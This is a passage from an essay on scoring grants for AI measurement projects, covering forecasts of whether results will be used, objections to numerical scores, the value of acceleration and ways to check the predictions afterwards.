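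The gap between the last two columns matters more than either column alone, because a funder who looked only at the chance of success would support the projects that need the money least. The Tarbell Center, which supports journalists who cover AI, is the most likely to succeed, but it already has a large budget, so a donation would change little. FutureSearch found that Timaeus has merged into a bigger organisation with its own money, so its gap is small too. For ControlAI, the first $250,000 adds 15 points and the next $750,000 adds only 16.

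The forecasts cover only the probability of use and part of the counterfactual in the score. They don't measure the value of the outcomes, so a point for ControlAI can't be compared with a point for Transluce. They also leave out acceleration. FutureSearch excluded projects that didn't suit its question, such as community spaces and efforts to raise awareness. It didn't contact the applicants, and it warns that its forecaster puts little effort into red flags that barely affect the outcome.

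A forecast that counts only publicly documented use also misses real use. Some AI companies already use Transluce's tools privately, and the forecast is low mainly because they seldom say so in official reports. Private use is just as valuable to a funder who wants to affect decisions.

The forecasts with no donation also assume that another donor might step in. FutureSearch's *Forecast a Decision* shows how users can change this assumption, for instance by specifying that nobody else will fill the gap, and how they can add facts about themselves. The published run included no such facts, so a funder whose grants attract other donors might have a larger effect than the table implies.

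Nobody can check the forecasts until the end of 2028, and FutureSearch sells the tool that made them. FutureSearch reports good results on thousands of other questions. It also gave three of the proposals to Anthropic's Claude, with the same background and outcomes. Claude relied on ControlAI's own count of its supporters and gave the group a 55% chance with no donation, while FutureSearch's forecaster gave 39%. Claude described an evaluation of ControlAI as independent, although the evaluators overlapped with the group's staff. But for a lab working on ways to prove how a model was trained, Claude found favourable evidence that FutureSearch had missed, and gave a 28% chance where the forecaster gave 11%.

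For 11 of the 18 proposals, that 17-point disagreement is larger than the estimated effect of full funding. If a forecaster is equally wrong at every level of funding, the errors cancel when you subtract one probability from another, so the estimated effects may be more reliable than the probabilities. Still, at $3 per proposal, a funder can afford to run several forecasters and look closely at the proposals they disagree on.

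### Objections to scoring

Critics will say that the score is falsely precise, and there is evidence for this. Of the six researchers who valued Open Philanthropy's 2018 grants, five used two methods, and the same person's two 90% ranges for a grant often didn't overlap. After an hour of discussion, the different researchers' ranges mostly overlapped, but deference could explain that as easily as shared knowledge. Even in global health, where there are far more data, GiveWell (2023) concedes that its analyses "necessarily involve subjective judgments". According to *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder* (Brown, Salisbury and Ball, 2025), GiveWell's staff use the value of information as only one input when they decide whether to fund research.

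The funder can avoid most of the false precision by reporting break-even points instead of scores. Nobody knows whether a regulator will use a result 15% or 25% of the time. But officials who have ignored the last four reports will probably use it less often than the break-even rate of 18%, and officials who commissioned the test will probably use it more often. Where the plausible range includes the break-even point, as it does for the public benchmark, the score doesn't settle whether to fund the proposal, and the funder has to decide on other grounds, such as the quality of the team.

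A harder objection to answer is that many benefits are too diffuse to tie to any named decision. The essay *Measuring is not enough anymore* calls METR's task-horizon graph harmful overall, but credits it with helping safety researchers plan their work and judge which harmful actions an AI system could carry out. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, can't publish many of the decisions it has affected. In one case it can discuss, its forecasters expected most existing benchmarks to saturate within a few years, which helped prompt Open Philanthropy's call for harder ones, a decision nobody would have named in advance.

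Funders can estimate some diffuse benefits by naming a group instead of a person. Suppose a benchmark helps 200 researchers, who each cost $200,000 a year, choose projects that are 1% more valuable. If their work is valued at cost, the benchmark produces about $400,000 of extra research a year. That could pay for a modest benchmark within two years, but it wouldn't make up for even one day of acceleration, or $27 million at the rate assumed above. For benefits that can't be tied even to a group, a funder might accept that it is making a bet and set aside a fixed share of its measurement budget, because without a limit every applicant whose work changes no decision will claim diffuse benefits.

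Applicants will also learn to game the score, most easily by finding a friendly official who will promise to act on any result. The funder should contact owners itself, ask for their plans before naming the applicant, and check what they did with earlier results. Claude's treatment of ControlAI's supporter count shows why an automated version needs the same care. These checks won't catch every case, and busy officials may not reply. Some officials can't legally commit to a decision in advance, and applicants shouldn't lose points for that.

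Finally, people disagree about whether getting AI sooner is harmful. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases soon may count each day gained as a benefit. Others doubt that steering developers towards a particular ability changes the overall pace of AI progress much. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites an argument by Erdil and Barnett that automating AI research alone probably won't accelerate AI progress. If they are right, a benchmark for that ability would be much less dangerous.

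This disagreement can reverse the ranking of the two proposals. With the other inputs in the middle of their ranges, the scores are:

| View of a day's acceleration | Public agent benchmark | Private inside audit |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 0.027 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Makes no difference | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Worth 0.027 | 0.59 | 0.39 |

A funder who thinks acceleration is even mildly good (worth more than about 0.005 a day) should prefer the public benchmark. More evidence about benchmarks won't settle this, because the sign of acceleration's value depends on the funder's views about AI. The people who approve grants should agree on that sign before they see any proposals. Otherwise each can choose the value that favours a project they already like.

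### Checking the predictions afterwards

Before paying, the funder should write down the probability of each result, what each owner said they would do and by when, the estimated probability of use, and any sign of acceleration it would expect to see. About a year after the result, someone who didn't recommend the grant should ask the owners what they did and what other evidence they had by then. For acceleration, the same person could compare scores on public and private tasks and look for the measurement in companies' release posts.

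The owners' answers will be imperfect, since people like to say that evidence persuaded them. The funder can check those answers against the plans the owners wrote before the grant. If an official already planned to require safeguards and then did so, the result didn't change the decision. When several proposals have nearly the same score, the funder could also choose among them at random and later compare the decisions that the funded and unfunded measurements were meant to inform.

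A funder can learn very little from one grant about whether its estimates are accurate. Suppose it estimates a 30% chance that someone will use the results of each grant. If that estimate is right, there is still a 17% chance that nobody uses the results of any of five grants. With twenty such grants, the funder should expect about six results to be used, and the chance of one or none is below 1%. A funder that makes five measurement grants a year would therefore need about four years of records to find out whether it has been seriously overestimating its influence.
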